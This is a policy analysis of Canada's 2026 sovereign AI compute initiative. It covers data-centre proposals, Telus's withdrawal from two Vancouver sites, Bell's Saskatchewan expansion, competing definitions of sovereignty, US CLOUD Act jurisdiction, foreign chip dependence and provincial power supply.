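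Scott reported that the plan still appeared to be under development. The government seemed likely to group smaller companies together, let them commit to buying capacity, and guarantee that the data centre would be paid for it. The government has used similar tools for carbon-capture and mining projects. With such a guarantee, a lender could rely on the government's credit for that part of the income, and a builder would have less reason to turn the start-ups away.

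The target is large by current standards. Scott cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that Canada has about 300 MW of AI data-centre capacity. However, Bell alone plans a 1,200 MW site in Saskatchewan. Mullin thought 500 MW would be "quite a lot right now" but perhaps only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. The government could spread the target over several projects and years.

An invented example shows what a backstop might cost. Suppose a group of start-ups contracts for 20 MW at $10 million per megawatt a year for five years. The contracts are worth 20 × $10 million × 5 = $1 billion. At the outset, companies responsible for 30 percent of that value fail, and the government has promised to cover every missed payment. If the capacity stays empty, the government pays $300 million. If the operator re-lets it at 80 percent of the original price, the new tenants pay $240 million and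 the government pays $60 million. In general,

cost of a full backstop = contract value × share in default × (1 − share of original price recovered)

The last term is the hardest to predict. Start-ups are most likely to fail together when demand for AI falls, which is also when an operator would struggle to replace them. If new tenants paid only 40 percent of the original price, the bill would be $180 million. Grouping many start-ups protects the government if one company fails, but does little if the whole market slumps. Solomon acknowledged in 2025 that demand for compute might not rise smoothly and said the government had to be "as careful as every other investor".

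An operator with a full guarantee would collect the same income whether or not it found new tenants, so the government's contract would have to require it to look for them. Alternatively, the government could cover only half of any loss. In the example, it would then pay $150 million if the capacity stayed empty and $30 million if it were re-let at 80 percent. The operator would have a reason to check its customers' finances before signing. But the lender would have less protection and might charge more.

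With an offtake agreement, the government could buy the 20 MW itself and resell it to the start-ups. It would owe the operator the full $1 billion whatever happened. If it resold the capacity at cost and the same companies failed, it would lose as much as under the full backstop. But it would decide who got the capacity and could give any unused capacity to its own departments. It would also have to run a business reselling compute.

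The $10 million price is a round number and probably a low one. At Brookfield's estimates, buildings and equipment for 20 MW would cost about $1.1 billion before electricity, which is more than the start-ups would pay in five years. Real contracts would need a higher price or a longer term, and either would increase the amount at risk. Even on the invented terms, backing all 500 MW would mean guaranteeing $25 billion of contracts. If 30 percent of that defaulted, the loss would be $7.5 billion if the capacity stayed empty, or $1.5 billion if it were re-let at 80 percent of the original price.

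The government has not yet settled most of the terms that would determine the cost: which companies qualify, how long they must commit for, how much of a loss it will cover, and how it will divide the 500 MW between backstops and purchases. *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026), a review for the Canadian Shield Institute, a policy research group, gives dollar amounts for several of the budget's digital measures but none for this one. Osborne also found no clear definition of "sovereign AI compute" in the budget documents and noted that Canada had a poor record of keeping the dominant American providers out of such programmes. If those providers qualify, a start-up could get its computing through the pledge without any Canadian-owned data centre gaining a customer.

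No public statement up to early December 2026 appears to link the 500 MW to the proposals from the January call. The pledge is for capacity that Canadian AI companies can use, while the call asked developers for proposals to build data centres. Officials could easily combine the two, since proponents have already told ISED about their costs, owners and prospective tenants, and a later agreement could backstop space reserved for start-ups. Officials could also buy or guarantee capacity at a data centre whose owner never answered the call.

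## Which projects has the call produced?

By early December 2026, the federal government had publicly named one project from the call. Telus, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, announced the project with Evan Solomon in Vancouver on May 11. It planned three data centres in British Columbia with a combined capacity of about 150 MW. In November, Telus withdrew from the two Vancouver sites, which made up five-sixths of that capacity. Its development partner, the real estate firm Westbank, says it will build them with someone else.

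Developers usually quote announced capacity, which is the amount they plan to build. Contracted capacity is the amount covered by signed agreements for power or with customers. The announced figure is larger and easier to change than the amount contracted, built or operating.

### The 160 proposals

Solomon said at the Telus announcement that the call had attracted 160 proposals, according to BetaKit's *Steel, concrete, and code*. He described Telus's as "the first one we are announcing publicly", which suggests he expected to announce others, but no second project seems to have followed. ISED does not appear to have published the applicants' names, the total capacity they proposed or a shortlist.

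If all 160 proposals exceeded the 100 MW threshold, they totalled more than 16 gigawatts (GW), about three times the 5.5 GW that the government expects Canada's commercial users to need by 2030. At Brookfield's prices, 16 GW would cost around $900 billion to build and equip. The total proposed capacity could be lower, since some applicants may have ignored the threshold, or much higher, since some developers plan sites of a gigawatt or more.

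Most of the proposed projects were never going to be built, and the number of proposals is a poor guide to how many serious projects Canada has. Entering the call cost little, and consortia could have proposed rival projects that depended on the same tenant or the same spare capacity on a power line.

### Telus's three sites

Telus opened its first "Sovereign AI Factory", its name for a data centre that sells AI computing, in Rimouski, Quebec, in September 2025. The British Columbia plan was to expand an existing Telus data centre in Kamloops, convert a building in Vancouver's Mount Pleasant neighbourhood, and construct a new building at 150 West Georgia Street, beside BC Place stadium. The capacities below come from Hemmadi, the GPU counts from BetaKit, the opening dates from a Telus (2026) release, and most of the status information from Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner in Westbank's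 two Vancouver AI data centre projects*.

| Site | Planned capacity | Planned GPUs | Opening, as of May 2026 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamloops | Up to 25 MW | 12,500 | Later in 2026 | Telus expanding it to 20 MW by the end of 2028 |
| Mount Pleasant | 26 MW | 13,000 | End of 2026 | Telus out; Westbank needs rezoning |
| Downtown Vancouver | Up to 100 MW | More than 50,000 | 2029 | Telus out; Westbank has not named its new partner |

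ISED had asked for planned capacities "greater than" 100 MW, which none of the three sites would meet alone. The largest, the downtown building, would reach "up to" 100 MW. The project qualified, evidently because ISED counted the sites' combined capacity of about 151 MW.

By the time of the announcement, Telus had secured only 85 MW of electricity from BC Hydro. It still needed about 65 MW more, in a province where data centres were competing for a limited supply of power. The 85 MW would have been enough to run the Kamloops and Mount Pleasant sites in full, with 34 MW left for the downtown building, about a third of what it was designed for.

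The company said the cluster would hold more than 60,000 GPUs and exceed 150 MW by 2032. Dividing one by the other gives the power available for each chip:

150,000 kilowatts ÷ 60,000 GPUs = 2.5 kilowatts per GPU

This includes each GPU's share of the servers' other processors, the network equipment and possibly the cooling, as well as the GPU itself. The site-by-site figures instead add up to more than 75,500 GPUs, with 2 kilowatts per GPU at every site. "More than 60,000" is technically true of 75,500, but it would be odd for a company to understate its total that much when advertising it.

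Telus may have been counting only the two Vancouver sites. *Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres* (Galea and Castaldo, 2026), an article in The Globe and Mail, reported that the sites would together hold about 63,000 GPUs and draw up to 163 MW, more than the 126 MW in the table. If 126 MW was the IT load and 163 MW was the power for the whole of both buildings, their PUE would be about 1.29 (163 ÷ 126). This is a guess, because Telus did not explain the difference in its release.

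Telus's main evidence of demand was that its Rimouski site had sold out. Hemmadi reported that Telus started there with 500 GPUs, which would need 1.25 MW at 2.5 kilowatts each. Selling out a site of roughly that size is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that Telus could fill one 120 times as large. Telus said it would build in modules as demand grew, which would have limited its losses if customers were slow to come but also made the full 150 MW less certain.

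### When were the sites supposed to open?

Reports gave different opening dates for Mount Pleasant. Telus said in its release that the site would open at the end of 2026 and grow through 2028, and The Canadian Press' *Telus and feds announce AI data cluster in B.C.* (2026) also gave 2026. Hemmadi gave the fourth quarter of 2027. Telus's release is the better evidence of what the company intended.

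However, the 2026 date was not realistic. The building, M3, is a six-storey office block that once housed part of the headquarters of Hootsuite, a software company. Westbank needed the city to rezone it to allow computers on the office floors and supporting equipment in the underground parking levels. Daily Hive reported that city council had postponed its decision until after the municipal election. The application was still undecided in mid-November, so even Hemmadi's date would now be hard to meet.

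The downtown site was due to open later but was further ahead with its permits. Documents Telus gave BetaKit in May indicated that the site already had the municipal approval it needed.

Telus had said its Kamloops expansion would come online in 2026. In November it said it was expanding the site to 20 MW by the end of 2028. This may not be a reduction from 25 MW, since Telus never gave a date for reaching that figure and could still add the rest later. Telus has not said how much AI capacity is running there today, so the 20 MW is best read as a target.

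### Did Telus sign a memorandum?

The written announcements from May 11 don't make clear whether the Government of Canada and Telus had signed a memorandum of understanding. The government said only that it and Telus were "advancing work" under the initiative, and Telus said that it, Westbank and the government were "working together on the details of this collaboration."

Galea and Castaldo reported in November that there was a signed MOU, and that Solomon and Darren Entwistle, then Telus's chief executive, had said so when they announced the project. When the reporters asked Solomon's office about the project, a spokesperson called the MOU a framework for exploring more compute capacity. The spokesperson would be unlikely to describe an MOU that did not exist, so Telus very probably signed one.

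An MOU carries no funding by itself, and in May the government had committed none. Galea and Castaldo added that the terms were not final, so the two sides had probably not yet settled what support Telus would get. There is no sign that the government has committed any funding to the project since.

Neither side appears to have published the MOU, so it is hard to tell what happens to it now. It may cover Telus's data-centre plans in general, in which case it could carry over to Kamloops and to sites Telus has not yet chosen. If it covers only the three-site cluster, most of what it described is no longer Telus's project. Westbank took part in the talks, but there is no public indication that it signed anything with the government.

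### Why Telus left Vancouver

Daily Hive broke the news on November 14. A Telus spokesperson said the company had "decided not to proceed with co-developing" the two Vancouver data centres, and gave no reason.

A source who was not authorized to speak publicly told Galea and Castaldo that local opposition was the cause. Hundreds of people had protested against the projects over the summer. A city councillor had also proposed stricter requirements for data-centre owners, including independent environmental assessments and possible fees. On November 24, MobileSyrup's *Vancouver considering stricter rules, oversight for AI data centres* (2026) reported that the city was considering tougher rules for new AI data centres. The source said the opposition would have made it hard to proceed, but that Telus remained open to opportunities at the same sites.

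Telus's debt was also mounting, and its shares had lost almost a quarter of their value since January, according to BetaKit's *Telus pulls out of two government-backed AI data centres in Vancouver* (2026). Entwistle retired in June after 26 years in charge, and his successor, Victor Dodig, a former head of the bank CIBC, cut the dividend and began selling assets.

The Vancouver plan was a poor fit for a company trying to save money. Under Entwistle, Telus had planned to buy the chips for some of its data centres itself. At Brookfield's prices, computing equipment for 126 MW would cost about $5.3 billion, and some analysts had warned that the chips could become outdated and need replacing. Dodig told analysts that Telus could instead connect other developers' data centres to its fibre network. He was also assessing a business in "shells", buildings with a secured power supply but no computers.

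Opposition and cost probably both mattered, since protests can delay a project and delay costs more when the developer has little money to spare. But opposition in Vancouver doesn't explain why Telus would also look at a business model in which it owns no chips, so the change in strategy was probably at least as important. Telus also had a reason to prefer opposition as the explanation, because shareholders are likely to be more forgiving if a company was blocked than if it planned something it couldn't afford.

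### What is left of the project

Telus's remaining share is the 20 MW Kamloops data centre, which is a fifth of the size that ISED asked for. Telus says it is still aligning its plans with the federal initiative and is considering other partners and locations in British Columbia, but it has not named any.

The two Vancouver sites would still pass the threshold together, at 126 MW, if Westbank builds both at the planned size. Westbank told BetaKit that it had already chosen its new partners, who are Canadian and "will meet sovereignty requirements". It expects to announce them in the coming months. Westbank is a real estate developer, so it will presumably rely on its partners to run the computers, and perhaps to buy them.

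It may also have to replace some of what Telus brought to the project. Telus said it had secured the 85 MW of electricity, but it has not said how much, if any, will stay with the Vancouver sites. A new partner would need its own customers, and lenders might be cautious. Daily Hive has reported that a court appointed a receiver, who takes charge of a property on behalf of creditors, for another Westbank site in downtown Vancouver.

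The government has not said whether it will transfer its backing to the new partnership. Solomon's office referred BetaKit's questions about the withdrawal to Telus and said Canada remained committed to building secure, sovereign computing capacity. ISED chose this project partly on readiness and sovereignty, and a change of operator affects both. Officials could reasonably reassess the Vancouver sites before offering them anything, particularly as ISED has 159 other proposals to compare them with.

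### Bell's larger project in Saskatchewan

Bell, Telus's main rival in this business, is building a much larger data centre outside Regina, which is expected to be the largest Canadian-owned one in the country. On October 1, a Saskatchewan minister showed off the site's steel frame (Simes, 2026, *Construction of Bell Canada's AI data centre in Saskatchewan scaling up*). The provincial opposition wanted the government to consult the public before any more building.

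Bell originally planned for 300 MW. It then signed an MOU with the Saskatchewan government to add up to 900 MW in phases, for a total of up to 1,200 MW. Telecompaper's *Bell to expand AI Fabric data centre facility in Saskatchewan* describes the MOU as non-binding and the expansion as the largest capital investment in the province's history. Under the MOU, Bell would also set up a head office in Saskatchewan for AI Fabric, its data-centre business.

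The frame near Regina is presumably part of the original 300 MW. The other 900 MW, three-quarters of the total, has only been announced. Friesen (2026) reports in *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum* that it still needs customers, power and approvals. The expansion is therefore at about the stage that Telus's downtown Vancouver site, one-ninth its size, had reached in May, although Telus had municipal approval and at least some of the power.

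Friesen puts the cost of the whole plan at $50 billion, though Bell would probably pay only part of that. At Brookfield's prices, buildings for 1,200 MW would cost about $17 billion, so Bell's figure must include a lot of computing equipment. If Bell rents the expansion to neoclouds, as it does with its other new AI data centres, its tenants would pay most of the $50 billion, and the project would depend on their ability to raise the money.

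No public source appears to link the Saskatchewan project to the federal call. Bell's MOU is with the province, and the federal government has not named Bell as a participant. Bell may still have submitted one of the 160 proposals.

### The 20 gigawatts on paper

Before the call opened, Canada had about 337 MW of AI data-centre capacity and more than 20 GW, about 60 times as much, "under planning or development", according to a presentation ISED prepared for Solomon to use with international investors. A government website lists the document as received on January 8, 2026, a week before the call opened. The Canadian Press obtained it through an access-to-information request and reported on it in July.

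Solomon's office said he had never used the presentation or cited the 20 GW figure to investors. It described the number as a snapshot of private projects at very different stages and said most of the capacity was "not expected to proceed". Projects still depended on financing, electricity, regulatory approvals and talks with local and Indigenous communities, among other things.

This is a sensible way to treat the number, although awkward for a department that had used it in a sales pitch. An earlier briefing note, from August 2025, listed 22.1 GW of proposals, with more than 18 GW of that in Alberta, where developers planned to use natural gas plants. A few very large projects in one province could therefore change the national figure by several gigawatts. Officials also noted that much of the capacity would serve American hyperscalers, so even if developers built all of it, only part would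 be sovereign in the government's sense.

The government's own forecast that demand will reach 5.5 GW by 2030 supports the same conclusion. To meet that demand, developers would have to add a little under 5.2 GW, about a quarter of the 20 GW, to the existing 337 MW.

Companies are building projects that are large compared with the 337 MW of data centre capacity Canada had in January. Bell's first 300 MW would almost double that capacity. In July, Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Alberta that would cost more than $13 billion. In November, Galea and Castaldo described it as under construction. Only one project from the call has been named, and the only part of it that still has a confirmed operator is Telus's expansion at Kamloops. The expansion would bring that site to 20 MW, or about 6 percent of Canada's January capacity.

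## When does a data centre count as sovereign?

Bell, a Canadian company, rents space in its new AI data centres to American firms such as CoreWeave and Cerebras, which bring their own chips and run them. Some people would call the result sovereign and others would not, partly because they use the word for different things. It can refer to:

- the location of the building and the data
- the ownership of the company, the building and the chips
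- operating control, meaning who runs the machines and decides who may use them
- legal jurisdiction, meaning whose courts can order someone to hand over the data
- the customers who get the computing power
- the origin of the chips and software

A data centre can meet any one of these tests without meeting the others. CoreWeave's site in Cambridge, Ontario, is in Canada and serves a Canadian customer, Cohere, but an American company runs it. A landlord like Bell owns a building but doesn't decide what its tenants compute. A Canadian cloud company could rent a room from an American landlord and keep sole control of its own servers there. A wholly Canadian operator could sell all its capacity to an AI lab in California. An American company could fill a data centre with Canadian-designed chips and still run it from Seattle.

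Data stored only in Canada can still leave the country in transit. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Appleton, 2026), a report for the Balsillie School of International Affairs, cites research showing that much of the internet traffic between Canadians "boomerangs" through American exchange points. A Toronto company that stores its files only in Kamloops might still send them there through the United States. Shared Services Canada, the agency that runs the federal government's computer systems, says the government's own network routes traffic within Canada. A commercial data centre's customers would have to arrange the same thing with their internet providers.

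Legal jurisdiction is the hardest of these to judge from outside. Two Canadian-owned companies could run identical data centres on the same street, but a US court might have power over only one of the companies because it has a subsidiary in Nevada.

### What the government has meant by the word

On the January intake form, ISED asked about majority Canadian control and about whether the data would be "domiciled" in Canada. It is easy to answer yes to both questions. Suppose Canadians own 51 percent of a company that owns 51 percent of a data centre, and foreigners own the rest of both. The applicant could truthfully claim majority Canadian control, but the Canadian share of the profits would be 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26 percent. ISED did not say whether data still counted as domiciled in Canada if an engineer abroad could open it remotely.

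ISED did not ask whether a foreign court could order anyone to hand over the data. It did ask about the applicant's operations abroad, one of the most useful facts for answering that question, but alongside the address and contact details. It could also have pointed applicants to an existing national standard. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Framework for Digital Sovereignty* (2023, revised 2026) sets minimum requirements for protecting infrastructure and data from "jurisdictional risks".

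Shared Services Canada had a fuller definition of digital sovereignty by February 9, six days before the deadline. In a briefing note for its minister, it divided the concept into three parts. Data sovereignty means that data complies with national law and stays under the country's jurisdiction and control. Operational sovereignty means control over how services run, without foreign interference. Technological sovereignty means being free to choose technology without depending too much on dominant or foreign-controlled suppliers. The note concerned the government's own systems, and ISED's form did not use these categories.

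ISED gave the most detailed definition in April, in its guide for SCIP, the separate competition for a public supercomputer. Canadian entities must own the core computing and storage equipment or control it by contract, with safeguards that limit a foreign party's power to cut off access on its own. Applicants may use foreign-made parts, but supply contracts should limit "lock-in", which is dependence on a supplier that would be costly to leave. Applicants must also show that Canadian experts will have enough access to suppliers' proprietary code to review changes to firmware, the software built into the hardware. These conditions test operating control far more thoroughly than January's two questions. They also allow leased equipment, so the contract's terms matter more than ownership.

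On April 23, Pierre Moreau gave a short version of this definition in reply to a senator's question about the January call. According to the Senate of Canada's record, he distinguished "sovereign compute", meaning powerful, Canadian-controlled data centres that serve researchers and businesses in Canada, from "sovereign cloud", which keeps sensitive information under Canadian law and jurisdiction. On that reading, the January call was about control and capacity, and protection from foreign courts belonged to a different programme. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a hospital that rents GPUs to analyse scans has to put the scans on the rented machines. When the senator asked how the government was protecting data from US law in the meantime, Moreau named three security bills but did not say how they would help.

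The national strategy of June 2026, *AI for All*, set a looser standard. In it, ISED called for infrastructure over which Canadians have "a meaningful degree of sovereign control". McIntyre (2026) reports in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* that the strategy also said sovereign infrastructure should operate under Canadian control and Canadian law. The legal condition is easy to meet, because every data centre in Canada has to obey Canadian law, including the one Meta is building in Alberta. Data centres differ in whether another country's law also applies to them.

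The November 2026 rules for the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller companies pay for computing, are the most specific about ownership. To count as sovereign, a provider must be a Canadian corporation with "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", operate its computing infrastructure in Canada, and process and store data there. In the fund's first phase, McIntyre reported, a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary qualified for the same subsidy as a Canadian-owned company if its machines and the data stayed in Canada. The fund added the requirement for Canadian ownership and control between March 2025 and November 2026.

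ISED told McIntyre that the definition applies only to the fund's new subsidy. The companies that answered the January call never had to meet it, so failing it would not break a promise. Westbank says that its new partners in Vancouver "will meet sovereignty requirements", which could refer to the January questions, the November rules or something it has agreed privately with officials.

### How a US court could reach data in Canada

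The US CLOUD Act, which became law in March 2018, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. American investigators had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not extend to servers abroad. Congress settled the question before the Supreme Court could rule, by requiring companies to produce data they control wherever it is stored.

An American investigator who wanted data from a Canadian data centre would have to get through several steps:

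1. Obtain the right legal order. For the contents of files or messages, this is a warrant, and a judge must find probable cause that someone committed a crime within US jurisdiction. For other records, such as a subscriber's details, a subpoena or court order may be enough.
2. Serve it on a type of company that the law covers. These are communications providers and "remote computing services", which sell storage or processing to the public. A company that rents out GPU time online almost certainly fits the second description.
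3. Show that a US court has jurisdiction over that company.
4. Show that the company has "possession, custody, or control" of the data.
5. Overcome any objection. The company can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order because obeying it would break another country's law, an argument from what lawyers call comity.

Most of the Canadian argument concerns the third and fourth steps. At the third, the court looks for "minimum contacts", meaning that the company has deliberately done business in the United States. An American company like CoreWeave plainly qualifies. A Canadian company might qualify through a US subsidiary, American customers or contracts under US law. Appleton argues that federal courts would add up a company's ties to the whole country instead of looking for enough of them in one state, which makes the test easier to meet. In his view, even a listing on the New York Stock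 Exchange helps to meet it. The U.S. Department of Justice maintains that the Act did not change which companies fall under US jurisdiction. That may be true, but a Canadian company that had American operations before the Act passed in 2018 may already have been under US jurisdiction.

At the fourth step, the court asks who can get the data. A parent company can usually order its subsidiary to hand over files, so storing data with Microsoft's Canadian subsidiary does not put it out of the court's reach. A subsidiary has much less power over its parent. Investigators can serve an order on a company's US arm even when a foreign parent or affiliate holds the data, according to Fekete and Salloum's analysis for the law firm Osler, *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* (2025). The court must then decide, as a question of fact, whether the US arm has custody or control of the data. If staff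 in Las Vegas can log in to servers in British Columbia, the court may well find that it does. A company that keeps the two systems separate has a better argument that its US arm lacks custody or control.

Encryption can defeat an order at this step. If the customer holds the only key, the provider can hand over only scrambled data, and the Act does not require it to unscramble it. This works better for storage than for AI, because a GPU normally needs readable data. "Confidential computing" addresses the problem by processing data inside a sealed section of the hardware that the cloud operator cannot see into. Customers can also keep control of their data by running American software offline on their own servers. Microsoft now lets Canadian organizations do this with more of its AI software, and one of its managers said it has "no ability to pass over data" from such a system, according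 to McIntyre (2026), in *Microsoft beefs up its digital sovereignty tech as businesses seek more control*.

How much this matters in practice is disputed. Fekete and Salloum found no documented case, as of October 2025, of a foreign government or police force getting a Canadian enterprise's data from a cloud service. They add that a start-up's trade secrets would rarely be relevant to a criminal investigation. Appleton emphasizes what US authorities could do, citing a Microsoft executive who told a French senator under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French government data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. US authorities have this power, but there is little sign that American investigators have used it against Canadian businesses, although the affected Canadians might never learn of an order. The risk looks small for a company training a model to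 sort invoices, but even a small chance of disclosure may be too much for defence files or the health records of a whole province.

### Why Canadian ownership does not settle it

Within days of the November definition's release, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compared it with Shared Services Canada's three-part scheme in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2026). He thought the definition did best on technological sovereignty, because the subsidy steers customers towards domestic providers. It also at least partly addressed operational sovereignty by requiring Canadian decision-making, though ISED had not defined that standard.

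Data sovereignty was the weak point. A Canadian-owned company that keeps data in Canada is subject to Canadian courts, but other countries can also claim jurisdiction over that data. As Geist put it, "Ownership is not the test", because whether the US CLOUD Act applies depends on a company's links to the United States and its control of the records.

The government had reached much the same conclusion before it issued the January call. In October 2025 the Treasury Board, which sets the rules for federal departments, released a white paper on digital sovereignty. *The Catch-22 of Canadian Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2025) draws attention to the white paper's warning that foreign courts might have jurisdiction over data even if a Canadian company held it or the servers were in Canada. According to *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts* (CFJC Today, 2025), the government could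 keep full legal control only by running a service itself or by using providers that operate completely under Canadian jurisdiction.

Few companies able to build a 100 MW data centre would meet that last condition. Geist describes a "catch-22" in which small Canadian firms may have no American ties but lack the money and security expertise to compete, while the big telecommunications companies have the resources but also deep links to the United States. Fekete and Salloum doubt that a fully sovereign public cloud is viable, because its operator could have no meaningful presence abroad and would miss the experience and revenue from competing there. In its January call, ISED listed exports among the benefits an applicant might describe, but selling computing to American customers gives US courts a stronger claim to jurisdiction over a Canadian operator.

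Canada makes the same kind of claim on foreign companies. The RCMP, the federal police, sought data held by the French cloud provider OVHcloud, and a Canadian judge upheld the demand because the company had a presence in Canada. This makes it hard for Canadian officials to argue credibly that such orders are illegitimate in principle.

Geist's preferred remedy is for Canada to modernize its privacy law and attach serious penalties to handing over data in response to a foreign order. A company could then show a US court that obeying would expose it to these penalties, and the court might narrow its demand. The Washington think tank ITIF also recommends a "blocking statute" of this kind in *From Sovereignty to Control*, and would require providers to challenge orders that conflict with Canadian law. However, in 1980s litigation involving the Bank of Nova Scotia, US courts enforced subpoenas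 even though compliance would violate foreign law, and Appleton notes that they imposed heavy fines for refusing. A blocking statute would give a company a better argument in court, but it could also leave the company paying penalties in one country or the other.

### The case for ownership rules

The Canadian Shield Institute, the policy group that found no clear definition of "sovereign AI compute" in the 2026 budget, welcomed the November rules. Its managing director, Vass Bednar, called them the clearest definition the institute had seen. McIntyre reported that the institute wants similar criteria for federal contracts more broadly and a narrower meaning of "Canadian" in funding programmes. The institute is concerned that a foreign company can register a subsidiary in Canada, hire a few people and collect a subsidy meant to build up Canadian industry.

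Geist's objection does not refute this argument, because they concern different risks. Even if Canadian ownership does not keep data from a US court, it can still keep profits and senior jobs in Canada. It also removes one route for foreign interference, since a Canadian-owned provider has no head office abroad that could order it to drop a customer. Officials can check ownership from corporate records, whereas checking operating control requires reading contracts and finding out who has the passwords.

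Ownership rules also have gaps. Owners can sell, so a data centre that qualifies this year might belong to an American company next year unless the government's contract prevents the sale. It is also unclear how ISED would treat a company with many foreign shareholders. By Appleton's count, US institutions hold about 45 percent of Rogers, one of Canada's big telecommunications companies, but few Canadians would call it an American firm.

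ISED's spokesperson, Leela Polushin, did not commit to using the fund's criteria elsewhere. She told McIntyre that the consistent principle was that Canada must keep control over "capabilities and decisions" critical to its national interests. Officials can therefore accept a foreign supplier where they judge the stakes to be low, or demand more than Canadian ownership where they judge them to be high, but data-centre developers must guess which decisions are critical. ITIF's *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026) goes further than ISED, arguing that security depends on enforceable control and that industrial policy is a separate problem. It would reserve the strictest rules for defence, intelligence and classified systems.

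That separation would help with the January call, in which ISED asked for economic benefits and sovereignty together. If the main aim is to build Canadian companies, the institute's ownership test is the right place to start. A department that wants to protect secret files should first ask whether foreign laws could apply and who holds the encryption keys, and it may find that a Canadian owner is neither necessary nor enough.

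### Telus and Bell

Telus and Bell are both listed on the New York Stock Exchange and have businesses in the United States. Telus runs its own cloud service on chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the GPU market, while Bell's tenants run the computers in its data centres.

The table applies the six tests to each model, taking an American tenant in Bell's case.

| Test | Telus's own cloud | Bell with a US tenant |
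|---|---|---|
| Building and data in Canada | Passes | Building passes; data depends on the tenant |
| Canadian ownership | Passes | Building passes; chips fail |
| Canadian operating control | Passes | Building passes; computing fails |
| Beyond the reach of US courts | Unclear | Fails |
| Canadian customers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Canadian chips and software | Fails | Fails |

It is unclear whether US courts could reach Telus, because its American ties are substantial but may have little to do with its data centres. Appleton points to TELUS Digital, a customer-service and data business whose US subsidiary has its head office in Las Vegas and more than 1,600 employees. When a company is based elsewhere, US courts generally look for a connection between its American activities and the case. Telus could argue that a Canadian customer's files in Kamloops are unrelated to its American business.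 That argument might fail, particularly if the American staff could open those files or the customer also did business in the United States.

Bell's parent company, BCE, has stronger US ties. In August 2025 it finished buying Ziply Fiber, an internet provider in four northwestern states, for about $5 billion, and Appleton thinks this "almost certainly" brings BCE within US jurisdiction. This may matter less under Bell's rental model, because a landlord that cannot log in to its tenant's machines probably does not control the data on them, and renting out floor space is arguably not a "remote computing service". An investigator would not need to involve Bell, since CoreWeave or Cerebras would have the data and both are American.

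Neither company's business model shows whether its customers are Canadian. Telus is free to sell to foreign companies. CoreWeave is an American tenant, but it serves Cohere at Cambridge, so some computing in Bell's buildings could also reach Canadians.

Two federal programmes could also reach opposite conclusions about the same data centre. Under the January questions, Bell could say that a Canadian-controlled organization had majority control of its project. Under the November rules, ISED looks at the provider that sells the computing. A start-up that rented GPUs from CoreWeave inside a Bell data centre would be buying from an American company, so it presumably would not get the sovereign rate. It would have a good claim to that rate if it bought from Telus.

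Telus's advantage may not last, because its new chief executive is considering "shells" that would bring it closer to Bell's model. These would spare Telus, which is short of cash, from paying for chips, but they would be less sovereign because Telus could hand operating control to whoever rents the space. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes a similar trade-off for the whole country: computing power that Canada owns is harder for foreigners to restrict, but there will be less of it and it will probably cost more than renting from American giants.

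### What foreign chips leave exposed

Both models fail the last test, as would almost any AI data centre in Canada. Suppose a foreign government stopped all GPU sales to a Canadian operator, and 5 percent of the operator's chips failed each year. After three years, the operator would still have about 86 percent of its chips (0.95³). It could serve most of its existing customers, but it could not expand, and competitors elsewhere would be using newer chips that did more work with the same electricity.

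The software that comes with the chips could cause trouble sooner. GPUs need firmware and drivers, which let other software use them, and the manufacturer supplies updates to fix faults and security holes. An operator that lost access to updates could keep running, but attackers would have a growing list of known weaknesses to use. Switching to another manufacturer's chips might mean rewriting the programs that customers had built for the old ones. The SCIP conditions on lock-in and code review are meant for problems like these. They would help Canadian experts spot a harmful change in an update, but they can't make a foreign company keep supplying updates.

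Bell's model also makes the service dependent on Bell's tenants. If the US government ordered an American tenant to stop serving a Canadian customer, the service could end the same day. Bell would still have the building, its power supply and a claim for rent, but not the right or the passwords to run the tenant's machines. It could look for a new tenant, who would need to find chips. Telus would be better off in the short run because it would already have the machines and people who know how to operate them.

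Canada has limited options for reducing this dependence. It could support domestic chip designers such as Tenstorrent, which is lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts, according to a headline by McIntyre. But a chip designed in Canada would still need a factory, and the advanced ones are abroad. GoGeomatics' *The Sovereign Illusion* quotes a Munk report's conclusion that, given the cost of hardware and cloud markets, "isolationism is a fiscal impossibility". Osman (2025) reported in *New federal white paper aims to define digital sovereignty* that the Treasury Board's white paper also referred to managing "interdependences" with global suppliers. For an operator, this could mean stocking spare parts, buying from more than one manufacturer and writing software that runs on several kinds of chip.

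The AI models can also be foreign, and Geist has warned that Canada could be locked out of the most capable ones. A Canadian-owned data centre would not prevent this if the developer kept its model on its own servers. The centre could run models from Canadian developers such as Cohere, or open-weight models, which anyone can download and which keep working even if the developer stops releasing new versions.

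## Who supplies the electricity, and what do host communities get?

The federal government can sign an MOU with a data-centre developer, but it can't promise the developer any electricity. Section 92A of the Constitution Act, 1867 gives each province the exclusive right to make laws about generating power within its borders. British Columbia, Quebec and Saskatchewan also own their main utilities, and provincial governments or regulators decide what customers pay. A developer that ISED has chosen still has to persuade a province to supply electricity, and the province may prefer to keep it for a mine or a sawmill.

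Federal backing may help a developer a little. In its contest, BC Hydro gives 30 percent of the marks for data sovereignty. The Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines' *Economic and Strategic Assessment Framework for New Data Centres* (2026), a draft from August, included a preference for Canadian-owned data centres and for projects that fit federal data goals. A developer could cite its MOU in either province, but provincial officials would decide how much weight to give it.

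### How much electricity is 100 megawatts?

A site that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh). BC Hydro equates 5,000 GWh with the annual use of 500,000 homes, according to Campbell River Mirror's *Responses to BC Hydro’s latest call for power include 13 wind projects* (2026). At that rate of 10,000 kilowatt-hours per home, the site would use as much electricity as 87,600 homes. Few data centres run at full load all the time, and at an average of 80 percent of full load, the site would use as much as about 70,000 homes.

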